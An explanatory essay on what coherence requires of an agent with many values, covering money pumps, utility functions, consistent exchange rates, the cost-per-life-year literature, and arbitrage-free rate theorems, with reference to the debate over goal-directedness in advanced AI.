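# Consistent exchange rates between values: how much coherence requires of an agent that cares about many things

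## Values, exchange rates and what coherence means

An exchange rate between values is the amount of one thing that an agent would give up to get one more unit of something else it cares about. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or an AI system. Economists use these rates to describe how people divide their time and money, and philosophers of rationality ask which patterns of rates make sense. In the debate about advanced AI, many writers hold that a capable agent will be coherent, meaning roughly that its choices will not work against each other. They also hold that a coherent agent acts as if it had one utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

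On one reading, a coherent agent may care about as many things as it likes, so long as it trades them at consistent rates. Readers often assume a much stronger requirement, that the agent must have one simple goal and reduce honesty, lives saved and everything else it cares about to that goal. How much weaker the first requirement is depends on what "consistent" means, and people use the word for at least three different demands.

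### Three values and the rates between them

Nadia, a nurse, is comparing two jobs. She has three values, meaning things she cares about for their own sake: evenings with her children, patients she treats, and hours playing the cello. Each week, the clinic job would give her 3 evenings, 40 patients and 5 hours of cello, and the hospital job would give her 4 evenings, 32 patients and 4 hours of cello. Each list is a bundle, a statement of how much of each value an outcome contains.

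If Nadia would rather have the clinic's bundle, she has a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to Nadia and leaves open which job is better in any impersonal sense. It is comparative because she might think both jobs are dreadful and still prefer one. If she regards the two as exactly equal, she is indifferent between them. (She might also be unable to rank them at all, in which case her preferences are incomplete. That possibility makes trouble for several of the arguments below.)

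We can find her exchange rates by asking how much of one thing she would give up for another. Suppose she would give up either 10 patients or 2 hours of music for one more evening, and would just as readily make either trade in reverse. Then an hour of music is worth 5 patients to her, even if she has never thought about it. Economists call such a rate the marginal rate of substitution.

With these rates Nadia can score any bundle, giving it 10 points for each evening, 1 for each patient and 5 for each hour of music. The clinic gets 30 + 40 + 25 = 95 and the hospital gets 40 + 32 + 20 = 92, so she takes the clinic. This scoring rule is a utility function. She would make the same choice if every score were doubled or had a million added to it, so the size of a score means nothing on its own.

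Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure, and thought people preferred whatever brought them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure this quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists then took preferences as basic and constructed the numbers to fit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, likewise insists in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that nothing in the theory shows utility to be a separate thing that an agent ought to pursue instead of what it already wants. Any value can serve as the unit. Nadia's scores are in patients, since a patient counts for 1.

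### The pizza cycle

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should fit a scoring rule starts with preferences that cannot fit one. Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because onion would have to score both higher and lower than mushroom. But this shows only that the preferences do not fit the mathematics, which the diner may not care about.

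An agent may care about her money. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and the cook offers her pineapple instead for a penny. She prefers pineapple, so she pays. Before the slice arrives, the cook offers to change it to onion for free, and she accepts. Then he offers to change the onion to mushroom, also for free, and she accepts again. She will now get the same mushroom slice she was going to get at the start, but she has a penny less.

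This is a money pump, which is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that returns it to its starting point with less. The diner has also made a dominated choice, meaning that another available choice would have left her with more of something she values and no less of anything else. She could have kept the slice and the penny. This is true however much she cares about pennies relative to pizza, as long as she would rather have a penny than not.

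Yudkowsky points out that she would have kept the penny if she had ranked the three toppings from best to worst in any of the six possible orders, so the argument is not an objection to her taste in toppings.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to F. P. Ramsey, who used it in the 1920s against people with inconsistent attitudes to bets, and lists two assumptions that a money pump needs. The agent must be able to combine the things it ranks with some other good, such as money, and it must be willing to pay some amount of that good for every swap it prefers, however much it has already paid. A diner who prefers pineapple but would not pay even a hundredth of a penny to get it cannot lose anything this way. Johan Gustafsson, who defends the argument in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), replies that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin,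 however small, and that a small enough payment will be less than that margin.

A better objection is that the diner was not looking ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance. She can see that, once she holds onion, she will swap it for mushroom. So accepting the onion really means ending up with mushroom, which she likes less than the pineapple she would be holding. She pays her penny, takes the pineapple and turns down the rest. She has got what she wanted at a price she was happy with. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard pump, and he adds that losing to someone who knows more than you do is no sign of irrationality anyway. His repair is to change the order of the offers. In pizza terms it goes like this:

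1. The cook offers to end the bargaining at once: for a penny, the diner keeps her mushroom slice.
2. If she refuses, he offers her onion, and accepting ends the bargaining.
3. If she refuses that too, he offers her pineapple. If she refuses once more, she keeps the mushroom slice for nothing.

She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take pineapple over mushroom. The middle offer is therefore a choice between onion and pineapple, and she would take onion. That makes the first offer a choice between paying a penny for mushroom and ending up with onion. She prefers mushroom by more than a penny's worth, so she pays, even though she knew from the start that refusing all three offers would leave her with the same slice and the penny.

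The diner could also say that a mushroom slice she has paid for, when she could have kept it for free, differs from an ordinary one, and that she likes it less. Gustafsson answers that if agents may divide up outcomes as finely as they please, no series of choices will ever count as irrational. He would therefore separate two outcomes only where it would be rational to care about the difference. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that the argument needs a view about which differences an agent may care about, in addition to preferences and trades.

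If the money pump argument works, it supports the no-cycle condition, under which no series of trades that the agent welcomes may leave it with what it started with or something worse.

### One utility function and one simple goal

Most writers on AI draw a stronger conclusion than that. The research group AI Impacts gives a standard version in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021): if an agent's preferences can't be understood as maximizing expected utility, someone can manipulate the agent into giving up things it values for no gain. To maximize expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total.

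Getting from the pizza cycle to this rule takes several more requirements, including that the agent can compare every pair of options. Gustafsson derives the rule from four axioms. He thinks that money pumps establish three of them and that the fourth is supported only by something close to a money pump. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem proves what writers on AI risk have cited these theorems as proving. So it is safer to start with a modest definition, on which an agent is coherent if it does not make dominated choices, and to treat the claim that coherence requires a single utility function as one that still needs an argument.

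Even those who accept the claim disagree about what it implies. A participant in the forum discussion of *Contra strong coherence* describes one picture of goal-directedness as maximizing the expected value of "a simple unitary utility function". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to a similar picture. He writes that predictions that AI will inevitably seek power rest on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says that models have turned out differently in practice, since they pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from.

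That observation about today's models does not settle what coherence would require of them, because an agent with many motivations might or might not trade them off consistently. Amodei also expects models to become more coherent over long periods as they take on longer tasks. "Coherent" there seems to mean something like staying on course, which is different from having preferences free of cycles.

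Nadia's scoring rule shows that an agent can have one utility function without having one simple goal. Her function produces a single number, but it takes in three quantities, each of which she cares about for its own sake. It could take in three hundred, with a formula that fills a page. A forum essay, *AI agents have contextual utility functions*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things would bring about the same results as one that wants only paperclips: "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything." The essay accepts that the number is irrelevant, but argues that "monomaniacal" ought to describe an agent whose values never change with the context. An agent could then be monomaniacal about a hundred things at once. The disagreement is then about how steady an agent's exchange rates between its values are, rather than how many values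 it has.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

Katja Grace reconstructs the traditional argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). Its first premise is that, whatever you care about, you do best to assign consistent numerical values to those things and maximize the expected sum. This premise can mean any of the following.

**(a) The rates form no cycle.** Nadia's rates imply that an hour of music is worth 5 patients. Suppose that, when asked directly, she would give up 8 patients for an hour. Her rates then form a cycle like the pizza one, with quantities in place of toppings. Say she starts at the clinic with 3 evenings, 40 patients and 5 hours of music. She gives up 16 patients for 2 more hours of music, trades those 2 hours for an evening, and then trades the evening for 10 patients. She is back to 3 evenings and 5 hours of music, but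 with 34 patients. Even if the other side adds a patient to each trade, so that she is glad to make it, she ends with 3 fewer patients than she started with.

**(b) The rates are the same whatever quantities the agent has.** Nadia's scoring rule meets this demand, since an evening is worth 10 patients to her whether she has one free evening or six. Most people are not like that. CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, describes a worker called Karim who cares about free time and about what he can spend. He regards all the bundles in this table as equally good:

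| Free hours a day | Spending (€) | What he would give up for the next hour (€) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 540 | 94 |
| 16 | 446 | 70 |
| 17 | 376 | 53 |
| 18 | 323 | 41 |
| 19 | 282 | 32 |
| 20 | 250 | |

Karim would pay €94 for an extra hour when he has 15 and only €32 when he has 19, but a trader cannot profit by selling him an hour at the high price and buying it back at the low one. Once Karim has bought the hour, he has 16 hours and €446, and he will not go back to 15 hours for less than €94, because that would leave him worse off than he began. The €32 price applies only between 19 and 20 hours. To get him there, the trader has to sell him the hours in between, and on the way back Karim will want the same sum for each hour that he paid for it. Any round trip through the table that starts at 15 hours and €540 ends there too. So his rates meet (a) but fail (b).

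The two demands differ substantially. If Karim valued every hour at €94, he would think 20 free hours with €70 to spend just as good as 15 hours with €540. In fact he would want €250 with the 20 hours to consider them equal. Writers on coherence often move from (a) to (b) without noting the change. AI Impacts, for instance, supposes a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones, and expects that pressure to become coherent would probably lead it to treat a red ball as worth exactly 12 blue balls. The example does not make this rate depend on how many balls of either colour the creature already has.

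**(c) The rates are the same in every context.** A context is the circumstances in which a choice is presented, such as the other options on the list, the role the agent is playing or the wording of the question. Suppose Nadia would give up 10 patients for an evening when the advertisement says "appointments", but only 4 when it says "people on the waiting list". Her rate has changed even though the bundles are the same. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* represents this with a utility function that takes in both the state of the world and the context and gives out a number. An ordinary utility function, which takes in only the state, is the special case in which the context makes no difference.

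Demands (b) and (c) are independent. Karim fails (b), but he would meet (c) if his answers didn't depend on how the questions were worded. Someone who valued every hour at €94 under one wording and at €40 under another would fail (c), even though their rate was constant within each wording.

A rate might also depend on the state of the world, meaning some fact that the agent does not choose. For example, a dry coat is worth more on a wet day. A fixed rate is one that stays the same at every bundle, in every state and in every context. People who worry that coherence would make an agent rigid usually have a fixed rate in mind. On its face, the pizza cycle is an argument for (a). Whether the coherence arguments also support (b) or (c) is an open question.

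## Why inconsistent exchange rates waste what the agent values

The diner in the pizza cycle loses a penny, and only because a cook makes her the right offers in the right order. An agent with inconsistent exchange rates can lose much more than that, even when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save 3 lives. A liver transplant for Johnny, who is five, costs $1 million and will save 1. Training the nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and should save 100.

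### One price per life

The argument assumes that Robert has rather unusual values. He cares only about how many lives he saves, counts every life equally, and values money only for the lives it can save. He can also move a dollar from any item on the list to any other.

Suppose Robert pays for Johnny's liver and turns down the dialysis machine. No single price per life fits both decisions, because he has paid $1 million for one life and refused to pay $33,333 for another. If he reverses both decisions, he saves 3 people instead of 1 and has $900,000 left over. Leaving aside some trouble with large items, whenever he has bought lives at a high price and refused them at a low one, he can move the money and save more people. So if he is already saving as many people as he can, there is some price per life, say $500,000, below which he has bought everything and above which he has refused everything.

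Some lives can still cost him more than others. The nurses' training saves lives at $100 each, and the last item he buys might cost nearly $500,000 per life. The price at which he stops is what has to be the same across the programmes he funds. Suppose programme i saves Lᵢ(xᵢ) lives when it gets xᵢ dollars, and Robert can adjust the amounts a dollar at a time. Under the best plan, the slope Lᵢ′(xᵢ) is the same number, λ, for every programme that gets money. If one programme had a steeper slope than another, he could save more people by moving a dollar to it from the other. The price of a life is 1/λ dollars.

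That price depends on his budget as well as on his values. With $50 million he would have to stop sooner, at a lower price, although he would care about lives just as much. The price measures what he could have done with a dollar elsewhere. It isn't really an exchange rate between two values, since Robert has only one.

Yudkowsky admits that the result is less neat when some options are large. Robert can't buy an option that would save 100,000 people for $200 million, even though it works out to $2,000 per life. If he has $4 million left, he may have to spend it saving 8 people because he can't afford the $5 million option that would save 15. Yudkowsky thinks Robert still behaves as if he had one price per life, since he buys the best options he can afford.

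Someone who saves as many people as possible doesn't always act on a single price per life. Suppose Robert has $10 million. He can buy a scanner for $6 million that saves 18 people, or one or both of two new wards that cost $5 million each and save 13 people apiece. The scanner costs about $333,000 per life and the wards about $385,000, but if he buys the scanner he can't afford either ward, and he saves 18 people. If he buys both wards, he saves 26. So he should turn down the scanner and buy the wards, even though they cost more per life, and no single price fits that choice. A single price works exactly if Robert can buy parts of items, and approximately if each item is small compared with his budget.

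Picking the best combination from a long list of large items can also take more calculation than anyone can manage, and Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence is usually out of reach. He suggests that we might not notice when a powerful AI falls short of it, because we are unlikely to spot waste that even the AI could not calculate how to avoid.

Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind either. Suppose he accepts every option below $500,000 per life and refuses every option above $600,000, and the list has none in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then fit his choices equally well. He might think it wrong to put a price on life, and keep adjusting the plan until he can't see how to save more lives.

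### Taboo trade-offs

Many people do think it wrong. Yudkowsky took Robert and Johnny from an experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), in which 228 people each read one of eight versions of the story. In four versions, Robert could pay for Johnny's transplant or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. The psychologists call this a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. A sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with money is offensive. In the other four versions, Robert had one liver and two dying boys to choose between, which is a tragic trade-off between two sacred values. The versions also differed in which option Robert chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

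On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage at Robert averaged 5.41 when he kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. In the tragic case, where he had to choose between the boys, it was around 3.8 whichever one he saved. Long deliberation made people think better of him in the tragic case and worse of him in the taboo one, where he chose between Johnny and the money. In the taboo case, outrage was only 1.51 if he saved Johnny straight away, but 3.43 if he saved him after much deliberation. Deliberating counted against Robert even when he did what people wanted, but Yudkowsky overstates this when he says most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question, since 3.43 is below the middle of the scale.

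Yudkowsky replies that better equipment saves lives too, so Robert is choosing between lives and lives whether he admits it or not. This is a fair point about hospitals, though the story didn't tell participants how many lives the equipment would save. Tetlock and colleagues explain the anger differently. They think that part of being a parent or a friend is refusing to put a price on the child or the friendship, so someone who works out the price has already damaged what she was pricing. A person who values that refusal for its own sake isn't making a dominated choice when she gives up lives for it, because she gets something in return. She can learn from Robert's case how many lives she is giving up.

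### Uneven spending in practice

Governments and hospitals spend money on saving lives whether or not anyone works out the price. In the 1990s a team led by Tammy Tengs and John Graham, at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, tried to work it out for the United States. Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, compared 587 measures by their cost per life-year, meaning an extra year of life for one person. The median cost was $42,000. For medical measures it was $19,000, and for controls on toxic substances it was $2.8 million. Tengs gave these examples in a later report for the NCPA, an American think tank:

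| Measure | Yearly spending | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell screening and treatment for Black newborns | $182,000 | $236 |
| Heart transplants | $253 million | $158,000 |
| Seat belts on 3% of school buses | $1.6 million | $2.8 million |
| Control of radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants | $2.8 million | $5.4 million |

The screening programme missed a fifth of the newborns. By Tengs's figures, moving $45,000 a year from emission controls at the phosphorus plants to screening those newborns would add 192 life-years. The controls cost $5.4 million per life-year saved, so the people they protect would lose about three days of life in total.

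Tengs and Graham had national figures for 185 of the measures. Together these cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 life-years. The NCPA report estimates that the same money could have saved 1,230,000 life-years if it had all gone to measures costing less than about $600,000 per life-year, as Robert's rule requires. Tengs and Graham put the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

That number became famous, and it is probably too high. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, points out that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental and that the Environmental Protection Agency had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs told a Senate committee that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 measures in all. So at least 59 measures that the agency never carried out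 went into the calculation as if someone were paying for them, and nobody can save lives by moving money that isn't being spent. Tengs answered that, according to the experts her team had asked, some of these measures might be partly in place without any regulation. Heinzerling doubts that companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life-year. She also found duplicates on the list, where the phosphorus plants appear five times. (Heinzerling had testified against Graham's appointment as the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, so she was not a neutral reader, but her counts are specific and Tengs's answer to them is thin.)

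Two of Heinzerling's other objections matter more for the theory. Tengs and Graham discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. The discount rate is an exchange rate between life now and life later, and nothing in Robert's argument favours 5% over zero. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that, without it, banking the money to save more people later would always be better. Heinzerling replies that much prevention can't wait, because nobody can go back and remove a poison that people have already breathed.

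They also counted only life-years, although toxic emissions cause non-fatal illnesses and damage ecosystems too. A society that cares about rivers as well as lives should pay more per life-year for a measure that also cleans up a river. So uneven prices prove waste only for an agent like Robert, who wants one thing. For an agent with several values, the argument can't rely on a single total.

### Alice's apples and oranges

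Yudkowsky takes that step by letting Robert care more about some lives than others. Say a 10-year-old matters as much to him as five 70-year-olds, and he moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight 70-year-olds to one that will save two 10-year-olds. He is content to save 6 fewer people, because the two children matter as much to him as ten 70-year-olds. We can no longer object that he could have saved more people, but it doesn't follow that he can spend the money in any way at all.

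To show that he can't, Yudkowsky changes the subject to fruit. Alice likes apples and oranges, and all we need to know about her is that she would rather have more of either than less. She makes three trades:

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

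Someone who buys two oranges at 4 apples each, then sells one for 2 apples and the other for 3, ends up with 3 fewer apples and no more oranges than before. This is a loss whether she thinks an orange is worth half an apple or fifty apples, and showing it requires neither money nor a total value. The same thing can happen with lives. If someone lets 8 old people die to save 2 children in one department, and then twice lets a child die to save 2 old people in another, 4 more old people die and no more children live.

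Rates like Karim's, which vary with how much he already has, could explain why an orange was worth 4 apples to Alice at one point and 2 at another, but not why she ended with a bundle that is worse than her first one by her own standards. Economists have a general theorem on which sets of rates allow such loops. Alice could lose out this way even if no trading partner were trying to exploit her. AI Impacts describes a company that goes through three chief executives with different priorities. One week it tries to expand into textiles and the next it cuts everything outside its main business, so it wastes a lot of effort even though none of the three is trying to thwart the others.

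If Alice trades consistently, we can write all her rates in one unit, which Yudkowsky calls a utilon. If an apple is worth 1 utilon, an orange 2, a plum 0.5 and a strawberry 0.1, she will trade 4 strawberries for a plum, giving up 0.4 utilons to get 0.5, but she won't trade 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple, since she would give up 4 to get 3. Like the patients in Nadia's scores, the utilon is only a unit of account, and Alice still wants fruit.

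Coherence does not determine what the rates should be. Alice can value an orange at 2 apples or at 200, and Robert can favour children or count everyone equally. Counting everyone equally is part of utilitarianism, a moral theory that needs its own defence. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates costs separately from rates. It first uses evidence to estimate what each outcome costs, such as about $7,000 to prevent the death of a child under five with malaria nets, and then applies "moral weights" to compare different kinds of outcome. Better evidence about nets could change the $7,000 estimate, but it would not establish how much a child's life matters compared with other good things.

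### Where the step to a fixed rate fails

Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that if no relative values fit Alice's trades, then some other set of trades would have left her with more of some fruit and no less of the rest.

This is false if the offers come in fixed sizes. Suppose Alice can only take or leave each of the first two trades, and she accepts both, ending with 2 apples and 2 oranges. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold one for 2, so no fixed rate fits both trades. But her only other possible results were 8 apples and 1 orange, 10 apples and no oranges, or 3 oranges and no apples. Each of these has less of one fruit than she got, so none dominates her choice. If she is making fruit salads that each need one apple and one orange, she did as well as she could.

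A simpler case has three bundles of two values: (10,0), (0,10) and (4,4). None dominates any other. If the first value has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1, the bundles score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the first two bundles always scores at least 5, and (4,4) never scores highest.

An agent that prefers (4,4) to (10,0) must think 4 units of the second value are worth more than 6 of the first. If it also prefers (4,4) to (0,10), it must think 4 units of the first are worth more than 6 of the second. No fixed rate allows both, but an agent that wants some of each can hold both views, because each further unit of a value may matter less to it than the last. For example, it could multiply the two amounts instead of adding them, which scores (10,0) and (0,10) at 0 and (4,4) at 16. This product is also a utility function,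 so it produces no cycles.

Robert's case works better because a long list of small items leaves few gaps between the available bundles. If the agent could take half of (10,0) and half of (0,10), it would have (5,5), which dominates (4,4). When an agent can blend any two available bundles in any proportion, the set of bundles is called convex, and every undominated bundle ranks highest under some set of fixed weights. Even then, a different set of bundles may need different weights, just as a different budget changes Robert's price.

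Repeating a choice can have the same effect as blending. Suppose the agent meets these three bundles ten times and cares only about the totals. It gets (40,40) by taking (4,4) every time, and (50,50) by alternating between the other two. So an agent that makes many small choices has good reason to apply one rate across all of them, if their results add up. Food and sleep don't add up this way, since nobody does well by having all the food today and all the sleep tomorrow.

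### Whether an agent with a cycle has reason to mend it

So far we have assumed that waste is bad for the agent that commits it. Katja Grace has asked whether this is true from the agent's own point of view. The diner paid a penny to get back to her mushroom slice, but she also got three changes of topping, each of which she thought was an improvement. Someone with coherent preferences would say she is worse off, because she has the same slice and one penny less. But the diner doesn't have coherent preferences, and it is not obvious why she should count the penny and ignore the improvements.

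An inconsistent exchange rate between two things can make an agent's other exchange rates inconsistent too. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. A loaf of bread that it values at $2 is then worth both one apple and two apples to it. By chaining such swaps, it can exchange almost any bundle for almost any other without making a trade it objects to, as if everything were worth the same. It can conclude that it would be better off more coherent, but it can just as easily conclude the opposite. It could limit the spread of the inconsistency only by refusing to trade between the inconsistent values and the rest.

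A natural reply is that the diner can compare the start with the finish. She has the same slice and less money, and she prefers having the money. That preference is as much her own as her tastes in toppings. People seem to react this way when they notice that their choices have led them back to where they started. But this preference gives her a reason to stop trading at some point, and she can stop without changing any of her tastes.

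The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that changing cyclical preferences would be worth it for an agent who has them. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever option she chooses, she gives up one she prefers. She might care more about each of those preferences than about a dollar. Carlsmith imagines an agent who plans to pick one option and stick to it whenever he sees a money pump coming, and who guesses that the pumps he misses won't cost him much. Such a person might gain more by practising public speaking than by making his preferences consistent. Carlsmith also thinks that offering the agent an incentive is somewhat circular, because the promise of more utility means something only to an agent that already has a utility function, and the question was whether to become such an agent.

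AI Impacts makes the change sound easier. It says the creature with the red and blue balls would be very similar after settling on a rate of 12, "except a little less wasteful". Both views can be right because they fit different agents. The creature was indifferent across a range of rates, so it gives up nothing it cares about by settling on one, whereas Carlsmith's agent has three definite preferences and must act against one of them.

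Carlsmith sketches an argument against cycles that may be better than the one about lost money. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. It can choose between two bets on the same fair coin. One pays apples on heads and pears on tails, and the other pays oranges on heads and grapes on tails. The apple bet is better however the coin lands. If the other bet instead pays grapes on heads and oranges on tails, the chance of each fruit is the same as before, but the apple bet is now worse however the coin lands. Unless the agent cares which side of the coin goes with which fruit, it must prefer each bet to the other. It can't act on both preferences, even if it doesn't mind losing money.

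*One path to coherence*, a forum essay, argues that agents that lose resources through cycles in their preferences will tend to survive less well than agents that don't, or at least to control less of the world, whatever they think about the losses. The essay adds that an agent can make its preferences conditional in a way that satisfies the axioms of expected utility and still go on losing resources. The claim about survival is a prediction about which agents we are likely to meet, and it gives an agent with a cycle no reason to change. It also applies only where the cycle loses resources. An agent with circular preferences over things it never gets the chance to trade in sequence loses nothing, so competition will not eliminate it.

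## When a set of exchange rates is free of cycles

Alice lost three apples because she gave more apples for oranges than she got back when she traded the oranges away. A mismatch like this is easy to spot between two kinds of fruit, but with three or more kinds, an agent can lose things in the same way even though each pair looks fine on its own. Mathematicians and economists know which sets of exchange rates allow this. The answer is short if the rates are constant, and much stranger if they change as the agent trades.

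### Constant rates

Suppose an agent considers one unit of A worth 2 of B, one of B worth 3 of C, and one of A worth 4 of C, and will trade in either direction at these rates. It starts with one A and swaps it for 4 C. At 3 C for a B, those buy 4/3 of a B, and at 2 B for an A, that buys 2/3 of an A. The agent has lost a third of what it had in three trades that it thought were fair. After ten rounds it has less than 2% of an A. (Going round the other way would turn one A into one and a half, but nobody trading with the agent has any reason to offer that.)

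This agent would pass the test that the pizza diner failed, because it ranks a unit of A above a unit of B, and a unit of B above a unit of C, without a cycle. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) calls this ordinal consistency. The paper contrasts it with cardinal consistency, which is stricter because the rates must also multiply correctly. If price matters twice as much to a buyer as speed, and speed three times as much as looks, then price must matter six times as much as looks. The agent's rate between A and C is 4 instead of the required 6, so it lacks cardinal consistency.

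We can test any loop of trades by multiplying the rates around it. The loop above gives 4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The product is exactly 1 when the agent loses nothing by going around the loop in either direction. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) traces this condition for three currencies back to the economist Cournot in 1838.

A simple theorem describes all the sets of constant rates that pass. They are free of cycles exactly when there is a list of positive numbers, one for each value, such that every rate is the ratio of two numbers on the list. *Deriving Priorities From Inconsistent PCM using the Network Algorithms* (2015) credits it to Thomas Saaty, who built a widely used method for making decisions out of pairwise comparisons. The proof takes only a few lines:

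- If the numbers are a, b and c, a trip from A to B to C and back multiplies the agent's holdings by (a/b) × (b/c) × (c/a). Everything cancels and leaves 1, and the same happens on longer trips.
- If the rates have no cycle, pick one value, say C, and write down how many units of C each of the others is worth. The rate between A and B has to be the ratio of their two numbers, because otherwise the trip from A to B to C and back would lose something in one direction.

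Doubling every number on the list changes none of the ratios, so the list is unique except for its scale. Alice's utilons are such a list.

The theorem also determines how many rates an agent can choose freely. Ten values make 45 pairs, so there are 45 rates. Once the agent has set the rates between one value, such as honesty, and each of the other nine, the remaining 36 follow by division. In *Arbitrage-free exchange rate ensembles over a general trade network*, Palasek (2014) proves that those nine rates can be any positive numbers, and that fewer than nine would leave some rates undetermined. The nine needn't all involve honesty. *Pairwise Comparisons Simplified* (2013) shows that any nine rates will do if they link all ten values together. Nine rates among only five of the values would not determine any rate involving the other five.

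Those nine rates can be anything, so an agent can be consistent whether it would let a thousand people die to avoid telling one lie or tell a thousand lies to save one person.

The rates are also easy to check. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), an agent with a rate for every pair of values has no cycles of any length if it has none of length three. Ten values make 120 such triangles, but checking the 36 that include any one value, such as honesty, is enough. If some pairs have no direct rate, a longer loop can be inconsistent even when every triangle is consistent.

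### Margins and repairs

Few agents will trade in both directions at the same rate. Currency dealers buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and newspapers report the midpoint. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised & Active Learning for Edge Flows* (2019) analyzes the midpoints for the 25 most traded currencies at one moment in October 2018. A Canadian dollar was worth 0.671200 euros, a euro 130.852 yen and a yen 0.0113876 Canadian dollars. These multiply to about 1.00015, so converting a million Canadian dollars around the loop would gain roughly $150. Nobody can trade at the midpoint, though, and a dealer who tried this would pay part of the gap between buying and selling prices at every step.

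An agent can protect itself in the same way. Suppose the agent with the rates 2, 3 and 4 insists on getting 15% more than it considers fair in every swap. The losing loop now turns one A into 2/3 × 1.15³, or about 1.01, so the agent no longer loses anything.

*Non-conservative optimal transport* (2025) gives a general theorem for markets where the rate in one direction need not match the rate in the other. Such a market has no profitable loops exactly when its rates are consistent with some list of prices. The proof takes logarithms of the rates and treats them as distances, so multiplying rates around a loop becomes adding distances, and a profitable loop becomes a round trip of negative length. If there are no such trips, every good has a shortest distance from the first one, and those distances give the prices. An agent whose margins are wide enough to rule out profitable loops therefore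 still acts as if it had a list of prices. But many slightly different lists may fit its behaviour, just as many prices per life fitted Robert's.

If the margins are too narrow, the agent has to change a rate, and the mathematics does not determine which one. Raising the 4 to 6 would work, and so would cutting the 3 to 2 or the 2 to 4/3. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* describes a method for splitting a set of comparisons into a part that fits a list of numbers and a remainder made up of cycles. Applied to the logarithms of 2, 3 and 4, it spreads the correction evenly and gives rates of about 1.75, 2.62 and 4.58. In the forum essay *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav also looks for repairs that change the original preferences as little as possible. The smallest repair isn't always the best one, because an agent that is sure of its rate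 between A and B but has only guessed the rate between A and C should keep the first and change the second.

### Rates that change from bundle to bundle

Karim will pay less for each further free hour, so he needs a new list of numbers at every bundle, showing what a little more of each thing is worth to him. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, points out that economists reasoned like this before they had the idea of utility. They imagined a shopper who trades until his own exchange rate between two goods matches the market's. In the 1870s Jevons, Menger and Walras replaced this shopper with one who maximizes utility, and Hosoya asks what this change added.

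A list of worths at every bundle is a vector field. We can picture it as an arrow at each bundle that leans furthest towards the values the agent currently wants most. The rate between two values is the ratio of their entries in the list. The rates at any one bundle all come from a single list, so they automatically pass the test for constant rates. Any cycle must therefore come from how the arrows change between one bundle and the next.

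The agent welcomes a small trade if what it gains, counted at the current worths, exceeds what it gives up. In 1946 the mathematician Jean Ville proposed an axiom for agents like this: no path through the bundles on which the agent welcomes every small step may lead back to where it began. This is the no-cycle condition for an agent that trades a little at a time. (Gardes and Garrouste (2004), in *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory*, describe Ville's one-page proof on the subject as essential and largely ignored.)

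Hosoya proves that, if the worths do not jump suddenly from one bundle to the next, Ville's axiom holds exactly when the rates come from a utility function. This function gives each bundle a score, and wherever it is smooth, its slopes are proportional to the worths. One direction of the proof is easy. If every bundle has a score, each welcome step raises it, so a series of welcome steps cannot end where it began. The hard direction is constructing the score from only the worths and the absence of cycles.

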